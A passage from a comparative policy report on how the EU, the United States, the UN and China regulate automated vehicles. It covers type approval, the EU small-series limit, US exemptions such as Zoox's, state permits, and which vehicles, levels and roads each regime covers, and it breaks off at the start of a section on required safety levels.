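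An approval authority first consults Regulation 2018/858, the EU framework for approving whole vehicles, to decide how to treat a particular car, since publication alone does not settle this. A manufacturer applies in one member state, and the approval is valid throughout the EU. Annex II lists each subject, the legal act that contains its requirements and the categories of vehicle that must meet them. A UN Regulation can apply under this framework as a requirement or as an alternative to the EU's own rules.

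Many rows lead to Regulation 2019/2144, the General Safety Regulation. Its Annex I lists the UN Regulations that are compulsory in the EU. In 2022 the European Commission said it intended to use that annex to apply UN Regulation No. 157 to automated vehicles that still need a driver.

The General Safety Regulation required the Commission to write detailed rules for fully automated vehicles, which it did in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. An approval authority, or the technical service working for it, assesses the driving system against those rules. The manufacturer then needs approval for the rest of the vehicle under the framework regulation, which has a separate table for fully automated vehicles built in small numbers.

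That table adapts requirements written for human drivers. For example, ordinary cars must have a system that warns a distracted driver. For small-series vehicles that can also drive themselves, an entry in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) requires the warning to work in manual mode but not in fully automated mode.

### The limit of 1,500

Under the small-series route, a manufacturer may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the EU. A company with two approved types could therefore register 3,000 a year, and its fleet can keep growing because the limit resets annually.

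The EU registration limit is still restrictive for a business that depends on large fleets. The robotaxi fleets of China and the United States together reached about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Straits Times. A company with one approved type would need more than five years at the maximum rate to register that many vehicles in the EU.

The European Commission has been slower to lift the limit than it planned. In a written answer to a member of the European Parliament in May 2025, it said it would allow large-series production for automated valet parking that year and for the other uses covered by the 2022 rules by 2026 (European Commission, 2025).

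In 2026 the EU extended approval without a production limit to valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space. In March the European Commission added technical requirements for valet parking to the 2022 rules, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h. A second regulation, published on 2 June and in effect from 22 June, added a row for valet parking to the framework's checklist for vehicles built in unlimited numbers. A manufacturer needs that row to apply for an approval without the limit, so the March amendment alone was not enough.

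Neither amendment lifted the limit for driverless taxis, shuttles or lorries. After these changes, the position in the EU is as follows.

| Vehicle | Main rules for the driving system | Yearly limit for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car on motorway-type roads | UN Regulation No. 157 | no special limit |
| Car with automated valet parking | EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended in March 2026 | none since 22 June 2026 |
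| Driverless taxi, shuttle or lorry | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 1,500 registrations in the EU |

### When the EU will use Regulation No. 185

Under international law, Regulation No. 185 will bind the EU from January 2027, unless the EU objects or notifies the UN that it will start later. The EU backed the text, so it has little reason to do either. It is less certain whether a manufacturer can then use the Regulation to sell driverless taxis without a limit, because both 2026 amendments predate the June vote and neither adds Regulation No. 185 to the checklist.

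The EU's handling of UN Regulation No. 171, the rule for Level 2 assistance, suggests how long this might take. The EU published that Regulation in its Official Journal in November 2024. The Commission says it consulted national experts in July and December 2024 on changes to the General Safety Regulation that included a reference to driver assistance. The EU added a row for it to the framework's checklist for unlimited production in June 2026, 19 months after publication. If Regulation No. 185 took as long, its row would appear in the second half of 2028.

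That is a rough guide from a single case, and the Commission has reasons to hurry. It has missed its own target for valet parking, and Tuoi Tre News' *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) reported that companies began robotaxi trials in several European capitals in 2026. The Commission could also lift the limit by extending its own 2022 rules, as it did for parking. Until it lifts the limit, a robotaxi manufacturer in the EU should plan for a maximum of 1,500 vehicles per type per year.

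### Permission to drive

Approval allows a car to be sold, but each country's traffic law determines whether it may drive itself there. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, to which most EU countries belong, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an automated driving system can satisfy that requirement if it complies with both the technical rules and the national law on its operation. This exception applies only within the territory covered by that national law, so an approved car may be allowed to drive itself in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

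When the EU was drafting its rules for driverless vehicles, DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology trade association, asked the Commission to specify which powers belonged to the EU and which to its member states. It warned that certification authorities might otherwise not know whether to follow national requirements, EU requirements or both.

Germany was one of the first countries to legalize the use of Level 3 systems. Since 2017 its Road Traffic Act has allowed a person to use a Level 3 system that meets the international rules in force in Germany, which now include Regulation No. 157. That person may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. A system approved under Regulation No. 157 therefore meets the traffic law's requirement, and the car's owner needs no individual permit to switch it on.

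A driverless taxi must meet further requirements under provisions added in 2021. It may operate only in a defined area that the responsible authority, usually one in the federal state concerned, has approved. The vehicle also needs an operating permit from the KBA and must be registered. Its keeper must arrange for a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre.

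An EU approval can establish that the taxi's design is safe enough to sell, but the company needs a separate approval for each area where it operates in Germany. A company with an approval from France would still have to apply to operate in Hamburg, and apply again if it expanded to Munich. Whether the taxi should serve a particular district may depend on local conditions such as roadworks.

Experts are drafting a UN Regulation on marker lamps that show other road users when the system is driving. Under the proposal, the lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them, so the car would have to detect which country it was in. The European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about the proposed colour, turquoise.

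In June 2026, France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a declaration on coordinating cross-border tests of automated vehicles, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026). The declaration covers testing and does not replace the national permissions that a commercial service needs. Commercial services are still uncommon in Germany, despite its early start. The federal government gave a sobering assessment of the country's progress in a December 2026 evaluation report by the transport minister, according to a Politico story summarised in *Verkehrsministerium sieht erhebliche Hürden für autonomes Fahren* (2026).

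## What does United States law require, and what does it leave voluntary?

US federal law does not require an official to approve an automated driving system before the vehicle goes on sale, whereas in the EU an approval authority must do so. A company that fits its system to an ordinary car must ensure the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), but none of those standards specifies how well the system must drive. The federal government can act once the cars are on the road, and states can set their own conditions.

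### What federal law compels

Under the main rule, a manufacturer generally may not make for sale, sell or offer for sale a vehicle unless it complies with every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (*Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, Federal Register, 2026). Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA usually learns of a mistaken certification only afterwards.

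Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, certified that its vehicle met the federal standards even though it has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim in 2022, Just Auto reported. The vehicle's legal status remained in doubt until August 2025, when NHTSA closed the case, granted Zoox an exemption and required it to remove or cover any statement that its vehicles met all the standards.

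The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act also covers dangers that no standard addresses. If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must notify the owners and fix it free of charge, even if the vehicle meets every FMVSS. NHTSA can order a recall after investigating and hearing the manufacturer's side. It rarely does so, because manufacturers usually start the recall themselves.

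The way a car drives can be a defect when an automated system is driving. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into the robotaxi developer Avride after crashes in Texas. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the crashes involved changing lanes and responding to vehicles ahead and to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. NHTSA had reviewed video of several incidents and the crash reports that Avride had to file under a standing federal order.

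The usual remedy in a robotaxi recall is new software. Zoox recently recalled its software over how its vehicles handled heavy smoke, according to TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. A company that runs its own fleet can install a fix without waiting for owners to visit a garage, so recalls may work better for robotaxis than for private cars.

### What companies may decline to do

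The Transportation Department's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, was voluntary, as Fleet Owner noted. It encouraged companies to publish a safety self-assessment describing, for example, the conditions in which their system operates and what it does when it cannot continue. A company could publish promotional material or nothing at all, and it did not have to wait for a reply before putting cars on the road.

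The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal body that investigates crashes, examined the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle in Arizona. In 2019 it recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, but they remain voluntary.

NHTSA is now updating the guidance. On 30 July 2026 it announced that it would collect public comments on subjects including safety management systems, remote assistance and what a vehicle should do after a crash (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The updated guidance will be voluntary for American companies, whereas China's standard requires a safety management system.

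In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed a more demanding voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would have submitted to independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management systems. This would have brought participants closer to the kind of review that the UN texts require. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the World Forum adopted those texts. Inside Global Tech quotes the agency's reasons, which were that industry comments suggested few companies would join and that safety advocates doubted a voluntary programme would be comprehensive enough.

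### Why the steering wheel matters

The FMVSS mostly test equipment. The brake standard, FMVSS No. 135, limits a car's stopping distance. It does not address whether the brakes come on at the right moment in traffic, which NHTSA calls "an independent question" about the driving system's performance.

A robotaxi based on an ordinary car keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, so it can meet the FMVSS whatever software the company adds. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that many automated vehicles comply fully. Waymo's current fleet operates on this basis. The company needs no federal approval for its driving system and faces no federal limit on how many such cars it can use.

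Federal safety standards become an obstacle when a manufacturer removes the driver's controls. FMVSS No. 135 requires a brake pedal, which the Zoox vehicle lacks because no human will drive it. Other standards require equipment that helps a driver see, such as windscreen wipers and mirrors. Zoox must either add equipment that nobody will use or request an exemption. Federal permission therefore depends on this equipment, although the software that replaces the driver matters more to safety.

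### How an exemption works

The main route to an exemption is Part 555 of the federal regulations. The manufacturer lists the requirements its vehicle cannot meet and explains why exempting it would serve the public interest. NHTSA publishes the application, takes comments and then decides.

The law allows four grounds:

- compliance would cause the manufacturer substantial economic hardship;
- the exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature;
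- it would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle;
- compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

The exemption must also be consistent with the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act. Exemptions granted for hardship have their own limits. Any other exemption lasts up to two years at a time and covers at most 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles in any 12-month period.

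The Automated Vehicle Exemption Program is a separate route for research and demonstrations. It was originally open only to imported vehicles, and NHTSA exempted 347 of them for 295 projects in 31 states from 2016 to 2024. The Trump administration opened it to American-built vehicles in 2025, and Zoox received the first such exemption that August. Zoox could then carry members of the public but could not charge them.

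On 22 August 2025 Zoox applied under Part 555 for permission to run a commercial service. NHTSA invited comments in March 2026 and received 120. According to Inside Global Tech, supporters included Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the American Foundation for the Blind, while organised labour was critical. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted the exemption, which covers parts of eight standards. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026), so Zoox could deploy up to 5,000 vehicles in that time.

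This is the agency's first such exemption for a robotaxi, but in 2020 NHTSA gave Nuro a Part 555 exemption for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people. Smart Cities Dive's description of the new exemption as the agency's first is therefore accurate only for robotaxis.

As an unusual condition, NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as Zoox's driving system matures. These are the closest thing in federal practice to continuing approval of a driving system. Because Zoox's vehicle has no brake pedal, the agency has a say over the company's operations that it does not have over those of companies using ordinary cars.

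The American cap applies only to vehicles that fail a federal standard, whereas the EU's yearly limit of 1,500 applies to driverless taxis with or without a steering wheel. A company with a large fleet can therefore avoid the American cap by keeping manual controls in its vehicles.

In July, NHTSA also made exemptions easier to use. An interim rule lets the agency extend an exemption to vehicles built before it was granted. Previously, a company might have had to leave those vehicles out of a commercial service. The agency also promised clearer guidance for applicants and began reviewing Robomart's application for a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board.

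### Rewriting the standards

Exemptions are temporary, and NHTSA wants to change the standards themselves. This work predates the present administration, and National Law Review traces it to a broad rulemaking that began in 2018 and a request for comments in 2019. In 2022 NHTSA amended 13 standards that protect people during a crash, for instance to account for vehicles without a conventional driver's seat. Most of the remaining obstacles are in standards meant to help a driver avoid a crash.

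In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced an "AV Framework" with safety, innovation and commercial deployment as the administration's priorities. As a policy programme, it does not itself bind manufacturers. NHTSA has since split the old, broad rulemaking into smaller ones, which may let it finish the easier parts first.

| Standard | Subject | Main change proposed for automated vehicles | Announced in 2026 |
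|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS No. 102 | Gear display | No gear display if there are no manual controls | 16 March |
| FMVSS Nos. 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosting, wiping and washing | No requirement if there are no manual controls | 16 March |
| FMVSS No. 110 | Tyre information label | A label on the left, or elsewhere with NHTSA's approval, if there is no driver's side | 1 April |
| FMVSS No. 135 | Brakes | No hand or foot control if a human will never drive; same stopping distances | 26 June |
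| FMVSS No. 108 | Lights | New equipment specifications, including cyan lights | 23 October |

These are proposals, and manufacturers must meet the existing requirements until final rules replace them. In July NHTSA also announced that it intends to update the standards for controls and displays, mirrors and rear-view displays, electronic stability control, and sun visors and warning labels.

Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suggested that the lighting proposal favoured Tesla, which has developed a car without a steering wheel. Zoox would also benefit, because it has such a car too and its exemption includes parts of the lighting standard.

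NHTSA says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once these changes are complete. The exemptions' cap of 2,500 vehicles and special oversight would then end too. Unless a federal standard for driving performance is ready by then, a company could sell a vehicle with no manual controls on the same terms as an ordinary car, without any federal check of its driving beforehand.

### A federal standard for driving performance

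In July 2026 Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that NHTSA was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The agency planned to ask the public in October how it should assess that behaviour, a step that comes before any draft rule.

The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium with an affiliate of SAE International, which defined the automation levels. The consortium will gather data for the standard and, if it runs its full term, will end in 2029. A binding rule might not apply until later.

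The Safety Act makes it harder to write a federal standard for automated driving because it requires every Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) to be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms. In 1972 a federal appeals court interpreted the objectivity requirement in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a dispute over crash-test dummies. It held that a test must be able to produce identical results under identical conditions and that compliance must be based on instrument readings, not human opinion.

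A stopping distance fits that definition easily, but a safety case does not, because two competent reviewers can read the same one and disagree about whether it shows that the system is safe. NHTSA is therefore looking for "behavioural competencies" that it can check with repeatable tests, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. China's uniform test scenarios may be easier to write into American law than the safety cases found in both the Chinese standard and the UN texts.

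On 3 September 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented a national strategy whose first objective includes "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The other objectives are regulatory certainty, American innovation and easier travel between states. The strategy focuses on fiscal years 2026 to 2030, according to *America Leads* (2026), the department's page on it. The strategy sets out plans and does not itself create a duty for any company.

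### What the United States will do with GTR No. 26

NHTSA accepted comments on the draft of GTR No. 26 into March 2026 and received more than sixty, most of them supportive. The United States voted for the text in June, but the vote did not change American law.

NHTSA must now put the regulation through domestic rulemaking. It would seek comments on the adopted text and on how to turn it into a federal standard. The agency issued a positive statement after the vote but did not explain in it how it planned to do this, according to Inside Global Tech. Under the 1998 Agreement, the US government must send the UN a progress report if it has not reached a decision by late June 2027.

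The Safety Act requires standards to be objective, which may limit what NHTSA can adopt. The agency describes its own project as the first that could meet this requirement, which implies that it does not think the UN text meets it as written. Some of the UN requirements may first reach American companies as advice, since the new federal guidance will cover safety management systems and remote assistance.

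### Lorries and the bills in Congress

Driverless lorries are subject to additional federal rules. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates how companies operate commercial vehicles, and many of its rules assume that a driver is on board. When a lorry breaks down, for example, the driver is supposed to get out and place warning devices on the road. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, wanted to use lights on the cab instead.

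FMCSA refused in 2024, and Aurora sued. The company dropped the case in October 2025. The following January, the agency granted a temporary waiver that other operators could also use, and in April 2026 it sought comments on a five-year exemption. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the September strategy includes plans for freight corridors across state lines and regulations for driverless lorries.

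The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill that a House committee approved in late May, would establish federal safety requirements for commercial automated vehicles and let FMCSA override some state rules. The bill would still require a human on board automated school buses and automated vehicles carrying hazardous materials.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would do something similar for vehicles under NHTSA's authority. It would direct the agency to write safety regulations for automated driving and allow developers to remove manual controls. Another bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would give NHTSA one year to decide on each exemption request. Zoox's Part 555 application took just over eleven months, so that deadline would not have forced a faster decision.

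Companies cannot rely on the SELF DRIVE Act's terms while it remains a bill, and the highway bill fell behind schedule in the summer. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that the highway bill would not reach the House floor until after the August break, although Congress had to renew highway funding by 30 September. Wilson (2026), in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, reported that negotiators still had work to do in mid-September. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

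### What the states add

The Safety Act prevents a state from setting its own standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that an FMVSS covers, unless the state's standard is identical. Since no FMVSS covers how well an automated system drives, states can decide who may use these systems on their roads. A federal performance standard would limit that power, which helps explain why companies often support one even when they dislike regulation.

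California regulates automated vehicles more than most states do. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deploying vehicles to the public. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. A company whose robotaxis meet every federal standard may therefore still wait years before it can charge for rides in San Francisco.

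The permits also let the state act quickly. On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had already stopped driverless operations across the country when it recalled the software in its 950 vehicles two weeks later.

California has tightened some requirements for 2026. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also requires the company to give emergency workers a way to speak to someone there. The DMV's 2025 drafts of its new permit rules would also allow driverless heavy lorries in the state. They proposed minimum test distances at each permit stage of 50,000 miles for lighter vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy ones.

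Texas regulates driverless vehicles less strictly than California does. A 2017 law allowed them on Texas roads without a special permit if they were insured, carried a recording device and could obey traffic laws. It also barred cities from adding rules. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies operating commercially without a human driver to get authorisation from the Texas DMV, beginning in 2026. The company itself declares that its vehicles meet the conditions, and the department can suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

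Tesla's ride service operated differently in Texas and California in 2025. In Austin, it carried passengers with an employee in the front passenger seat and nobody behind the wheel. In the San Francisco area, where Tesla had no permit for driverless cars, it kept a human driver at the wheel. Zoox received its federal exemption in July 2026 but still had to meet Nevada's and California's requirements before it could charge for rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

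### The argument over checking before sale

In *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison defends the federal approach, arguing for removing "pointless barriers to innovative designs" while strengthening essential requirements and holding developers accountable for how their vehicles perform. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy adds that faster deployment could reduce deaths and help people travel.

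An advantage of the US system is that a company can change its software and use the new version the next day, without asking a federal authority whether the vehicle still matches an approved type. Enforcement after sale also covers faults that nobody thought to test for, such as poor driving in smoke. Objective standards protect manufacturers from an official who simply distrusts their technology, and make it easier for a court to decide whether a car complies.

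Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has long argued that companies should have to follow the industry's own safety standards before they put the public at risk. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of insurers and consumer groups, has called for a federal "vision test" to show that a driverless car can detect and respond to its surroundings. The NTSB's 2019 recommendation also aimed to have someone outside the company examine the evidence first.

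The Avride case supports the critics in one respect, because NHTSA began to examine how the system changed lanes only after it had crashed. An approval authority would at least have had to ask how the company tested lane changes, but it might also have missed the fault, and no one has shown that European or Chinese review reliably catches such problems. In the United States, whether any government body asks about this testing before the car drives on public roads depends largely on the state.

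Duffy's department and safety groups both dislike that dependence on state law. The department wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork, and safety groups want a federal minimum that protects people in every state. But NHTSA is removing old equipment requirements now and expects to have performance standards later, while its critics want those standards in force before driverless fleets grow much larger. A bill that overrode state permits before a federal standard existed would leave recalls as the main public check on how these vehicles drive.

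## Which vehicles, automation levels and roads does each regime cover?

The American equipment standards apply to every new car, whether or not it can drive itself. The Chinese, UN and EU rules on automated driving apply to narrower groups of vehicles. A small difference in a vehicle's weight, or in how it switches into automated mode, can put it under a different rule or under none.

| Rule | Vehicles | Automation | Roads and speeds | Automated parking |
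|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB 44721-2026 | M and N | Levels 3 and 4 | no general limit | excluded |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | M, N, L6 and L7 | with or without a fallback user | as the manufacturer defines them | no separate class |
| GTR No. 26 | categories 1 and 2 | with or without a fallback user | as the manufacturer defines them | no separate class |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | vehicles with a driver in the seat | Level 3 lane keeping | motorway-type roads, up to 130 km/h | not covered |
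| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | M and N | fully automated | a predefined area or route | valet parking, up to 30 km/h |
| US federal standards | all motor vehicles | any level, or none | public roads | no special rule |

### Vehicle categories

China, the EU and Regulation No. 185 all use the UN's lettered vehicle categories. Category M covers motor vehicles with at least four wheels that carry passengers, and category N covers those that carry goods. Ordinary cars belong to M1, which allows up to eight seats besides the driver's, according to *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*, a guide from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. GB 44721-2026 covers all of M and N, including buses and heavy lorries. The EU's approval framework also covers trailers, but only includes vehicles intended for public roads, according to its consolidated text (European Union, 2024).

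Regulation No. 185 also covers L6 and L7, the categories for very light four-wheeled vehicles. An L7 vehicle may weigh up to 400 kg without its batteries, or 550 kg if it is built to carry goods, and its motor may produce up to 15 kW.

The motorcycle industry's international association, IMMA, said in 2024 that it was premature to include such vehicles in the UN's work on automation, and Germany's representative replied that L6 and L7 include four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, *ACV task force status report to GRVA*, 2024). In March 2026 IMMA said that its members made no automated vehicles in these categories and that it saw no urgent need to adapt the other rules for them. It declined to lead that work. A company might therefore get a light vehicle's driving system approved and then find that the rules for the rest of the vehicle are still written for a human driver.

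GTR No. 26 instead uses Category 1 for passenger vehicles and Category 2 for goods vehicles. Category 2 covers any power-driven vehicle with four or more wheels built mainly to carry goods, and the definition on GlobalAutoRegs sets no minimum weight. The two UN texts may therefore differ less on light vehicles than their category lists suggest.

### Levels and fallback users

China's 2024 standard covered any M or N vehicle with an automated driving system, according to Code of China's translation of its scope clause. The new standard covers only Levels 3 and 4. Excluding Level 5 matters little for now because no one has built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

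The UN texts classify functions by whether they need a fallback user. An ADSF-1 function needs someone who can resume driving when asked, and an ADSF-2 function does not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an explainer from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

The Chinese and UN methods classify most products in equivalent ways, with Level 3 functions corresponding to ADSF-1 and Level 4 functions to ADSF-2. A Level 5 function would also be ADSF-2, although the Chinese standard does not cover it. The UN method has the advantage of using a single criterion, whether the system depends on a person. Engineers can disagree about whether a feature qualifies as Level 4, but they should know whether it needs somebody in the driver's seat.

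In China, a vehicle's automation level also matters under rules other than GB 44721-2026. A draft lighting standard published in October 2026 would let manufacturers fit blue-green lamps that show when the automated system is driving, but only on vehicles with a Level 3 or higher system that meets GB 44721.

EU law makes the same distinction, applying Regulation No. 157 to systems that need a driver ready to take over and Regulation 2022/1426 to those that do not.

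### Roads, speeds and owners

Regulation No. 157 excludes city streets and most country roads, but Regulation No. 185 does not. It lets the manufacturer define the operating conditions and requires it to show that the system is safe within them, so a Level 3 system for city streets will be eligible for UN approval for the first time.

China's standard applies to Level 3 and Level 4 on any type of road, with extra requirements for Level 3 on motorways and urban expressways. The government expects narrower use at first. Its September 2026 industry plan aims for highly automated driving on motorways, urban expressways and some other urban roads by 2030, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

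The EU's 2022 regulation covers only three use cases: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, "hub-to-hub" trips along a predefined route with fixed start and end points, and valet parking. Member states do not have to designate areas or routes for these uses.

None of these scope rules reserves automated driving for fleets. The EU list comes closest in practice, since a car that drives itself only in one part of a city is more useful to a taxi company than to a private owner. China's technical standard does not distinguish between owners, but a company that wants to charge for rides must also satisfy local rules. Shanghai's measures, which took effect on 30 October 2026, set conditions on vehicle approval, registration and transport operation that must be met before a commercial service can start.

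### Automated parking

China is writing a separate mandatory standard for automated parking. The industry ministry published a full draft on 20 October 2026 and is taking comments until 19 December. Like GB 44721-2026, it would apply to M and N vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 and require safety documentation and confirmation tests. Its proposed start date is 1 January 2028, six months after the main standard takes effect. Until then, manufacturers have only a recommended performance standard for these systems, GB/T 47031-2026. Another draft from the same October package covers cars that park themselves while the driver supervises.

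The EU covers automated parking in its main regulation and changed the definition in March 2026. The European Commission's 2022 wording covered only dual-mode vehicles in predefined parking facilities. The current wording drops both restrictions and covers vehicles with a parking feature that works within its operating conditions.

The technical requirements remain fairly strict. In normal use, the feature may start or stop only in a parking space or a designated handover area, so a driver cannot hand over on a car park ramp. If the design does not allow occupants, the car must not move with a person or animal inside. The June amendment to the approval checklist applies to all six M and N classes, so lorries and buses can have the feature too.

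### Why older rules had to change

Many of the older rules refer to a driver. The UN's mirror rule covers what a driver can see, and its pedal rule covers where a driver's feet go. The definition of M1 is also based on the number of seats "in addition to the driver's seat", which is hard to apply to a taxi without a driver's seat.

The British research company TRL's *PPR2033 Approval Standards for AVs Non ADS Requirements overview report* found that most technical regulations needed at least some modification to make sense for automated vehicles without a driver, a driver's seat or a steering wheel.

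The World Forum asked expert groups to screen its existing rules. By June 2026, the groups had submitted 92 amendment proposals across 88 UN Regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulations are numbered into the 180s, so the proposals cover nearly half of them.

In November 2025 the World Forum unanimously added categories X and Y for vehicles with automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *RE3*, 2025). Later amendments suggest that X covers vehicles that carry people but have no manual driving mode, and that Y covers vehicles that carry nobody. The European Commission's expert thought it was too early to define a "bidirectional" vehicle, one that drives equally well in both directions.

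The amendments would make the rule that protects a driver from the steering mechanism in a frontal crash protect an "occupant" instead, and extend it to category X. Under another proposal, a car with manual and automated modes would meet the ordinary requirements when a person drives and the requirements for automated vehicles when the system does. The steering rule needed a more basic change because it had no way to approve a vehicle without manual controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) describes a new series of amendments that provides one.

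The European Commission cited the revised UN rules on steering and braking as a reason it could lift the production limit for valet parking.

In November 2025 France's representative warned that some amendments might be late and suggested splitting the amendments between the June and November 2026 sessions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). The World Forum kept June as the target for all of them. Three subjects were still open in November 2025: crash protection for category Y, the lamps that show when a system is driving, and details of electromagnetic compatibility.

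The EU's 2022 small-series rules were its first to adapt requirements such as crash protection and emissions for fully automated vehicles, with or without a driver's seat, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU level*.

### A private car with Level 3 on motorways

Suppose a manufacturer sells a family car that drives itself on motorways at up to 120 km/h and asks the owner to take over before the exit. In China, GB 44721-2026 applies, including its extra motorway requirements. Elsewhere, the manufacturer can use Regulation No. 157 in countries that apply it, or Regulation No. 185 once it is in force. Under No. 185, the function would be ADSF-1. In the EU, No. 157 is the established route.

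In the United States the car must meet the same equipment standards as any other, but no federal standard covers how it drives.

If the engineers raised the maximum speed to 140 km/h for German motorways, or let the system continue onto a main road with no central barrier, No. 157 would no longer cover the system. The only remaining option would be No. 185, which the EU has not yet added to its approval checklist.

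A larger problem arises if the system improves enough that it no longer needs the owner on the motorway. China would treat it as Level 4 and the UN as ADSF-2, but neither EU instrument would fit it. No. 157 is written for vehicles with a driver who can take over, while a dual-mode vehicle under Regulation 2022/1426 may switch modes only at a standstill and must then keep to a predefined area or route. The owner would have to stop before joining the motorway, which would make the system much less appealing.

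### A driverless taxi without a steering wheel

In China, the taxi's driving system falls under the Level 4 requirements of GB 44721-2026. The rest of the vehicle must meet other standards, including GB 7258-2026, the revised general safety standard for motor vehicles, which also takes effect on 1 July 2027. It addresses intelligent driving, but the manufacturer would still have to check whether it allows a car with no steering wheel.

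Under the UN rules, the driving system is ADSF-2 and Regulation No. 185 applies. The body, seats and steering come under the older Regulations as amended in June. Regulation No. 157 does not apply because the car has no driver's seat.

EU rules cover the taxi under the predefined-area use case, up to the yearly registration limit. In the United States, the company needs an exemption for the missing controls, and again no federal standard covers its automated driving.

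The taxi would no longer be in category M1 if it had more than eight passenger seats, and under the GTR's definitions, a vehicle that carries standing passengers cannot be in the passenger-car class. The UN expert groups concluded that urban shuttles might need their own category in future if governments and industry ask for one.

### A small delivery robot

Which rules cover a delivery robot depends first on whether it uses the road or the pavement. A road-going delivery pod that weighs 500 kg without its batteries could qualify as L7, so Regulation No. 185 could apply to its driving system. A heavier one would be an N vehicle. IMMA saw no urgency in revising the rules for the rest of an L7 vehicle, so the lighter pod may be harder to approve as a whole.

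In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 would apply to the heavier pod if it operated in a predefined area. The regulation does not apply to the L7 pod, because the EU approves light vehicles separately, under Regulation 168/2013.

GB 44721-2026 applies only to vehicles in categories M and N. China calls small delivery vehicles outside these categories "functional driverless vehicles" and has so far left them largely to local governments, which disagree about what belongs in the group. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, has rules for delivery, mobile retail and security patrols but excludes street-cleaning vehicles. Yantai, a city in Shandong, also includes street cleaning and shuttles. In October 2026, Jining, also in Shandong, deleted an article on possible tests of such vehicles outside the normal number-plate system but did not ban them. The draft Road Traffic Safety Law would require national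 ministries to write rules for the whole group.

US equipment standards apply to a pod if its maker builds it mainly for public roads. That is why Nuro needed an exemption for its delivery vehicle in 2020 and Robomart has applied for one.

None of the automated-driving rules compared here was written for small delivery robots that travel on the pavement at walking pace, although a six-wheeled one would fit the literal wording of the GTR's category 2. The UN expert groups listed delivery robots, alongside shuttles, as a possible future category. For now, a robot's maker has to seek permission from national or local authorities in Europe, the city or district in China, and the state or city in the United States.

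## How safe must an automated driving system be?

None of these regimes requires an automated driving system to avoid every crash. China and the UN compare the system with a good human driver. The EU also compares it with human driving and adds an indicative death rate. US law has only a general test of unreasonable risk, which NHTSA applies to vehicles already on the road.

| Regime | Criterion | Source of the wording |
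|---|---|---|
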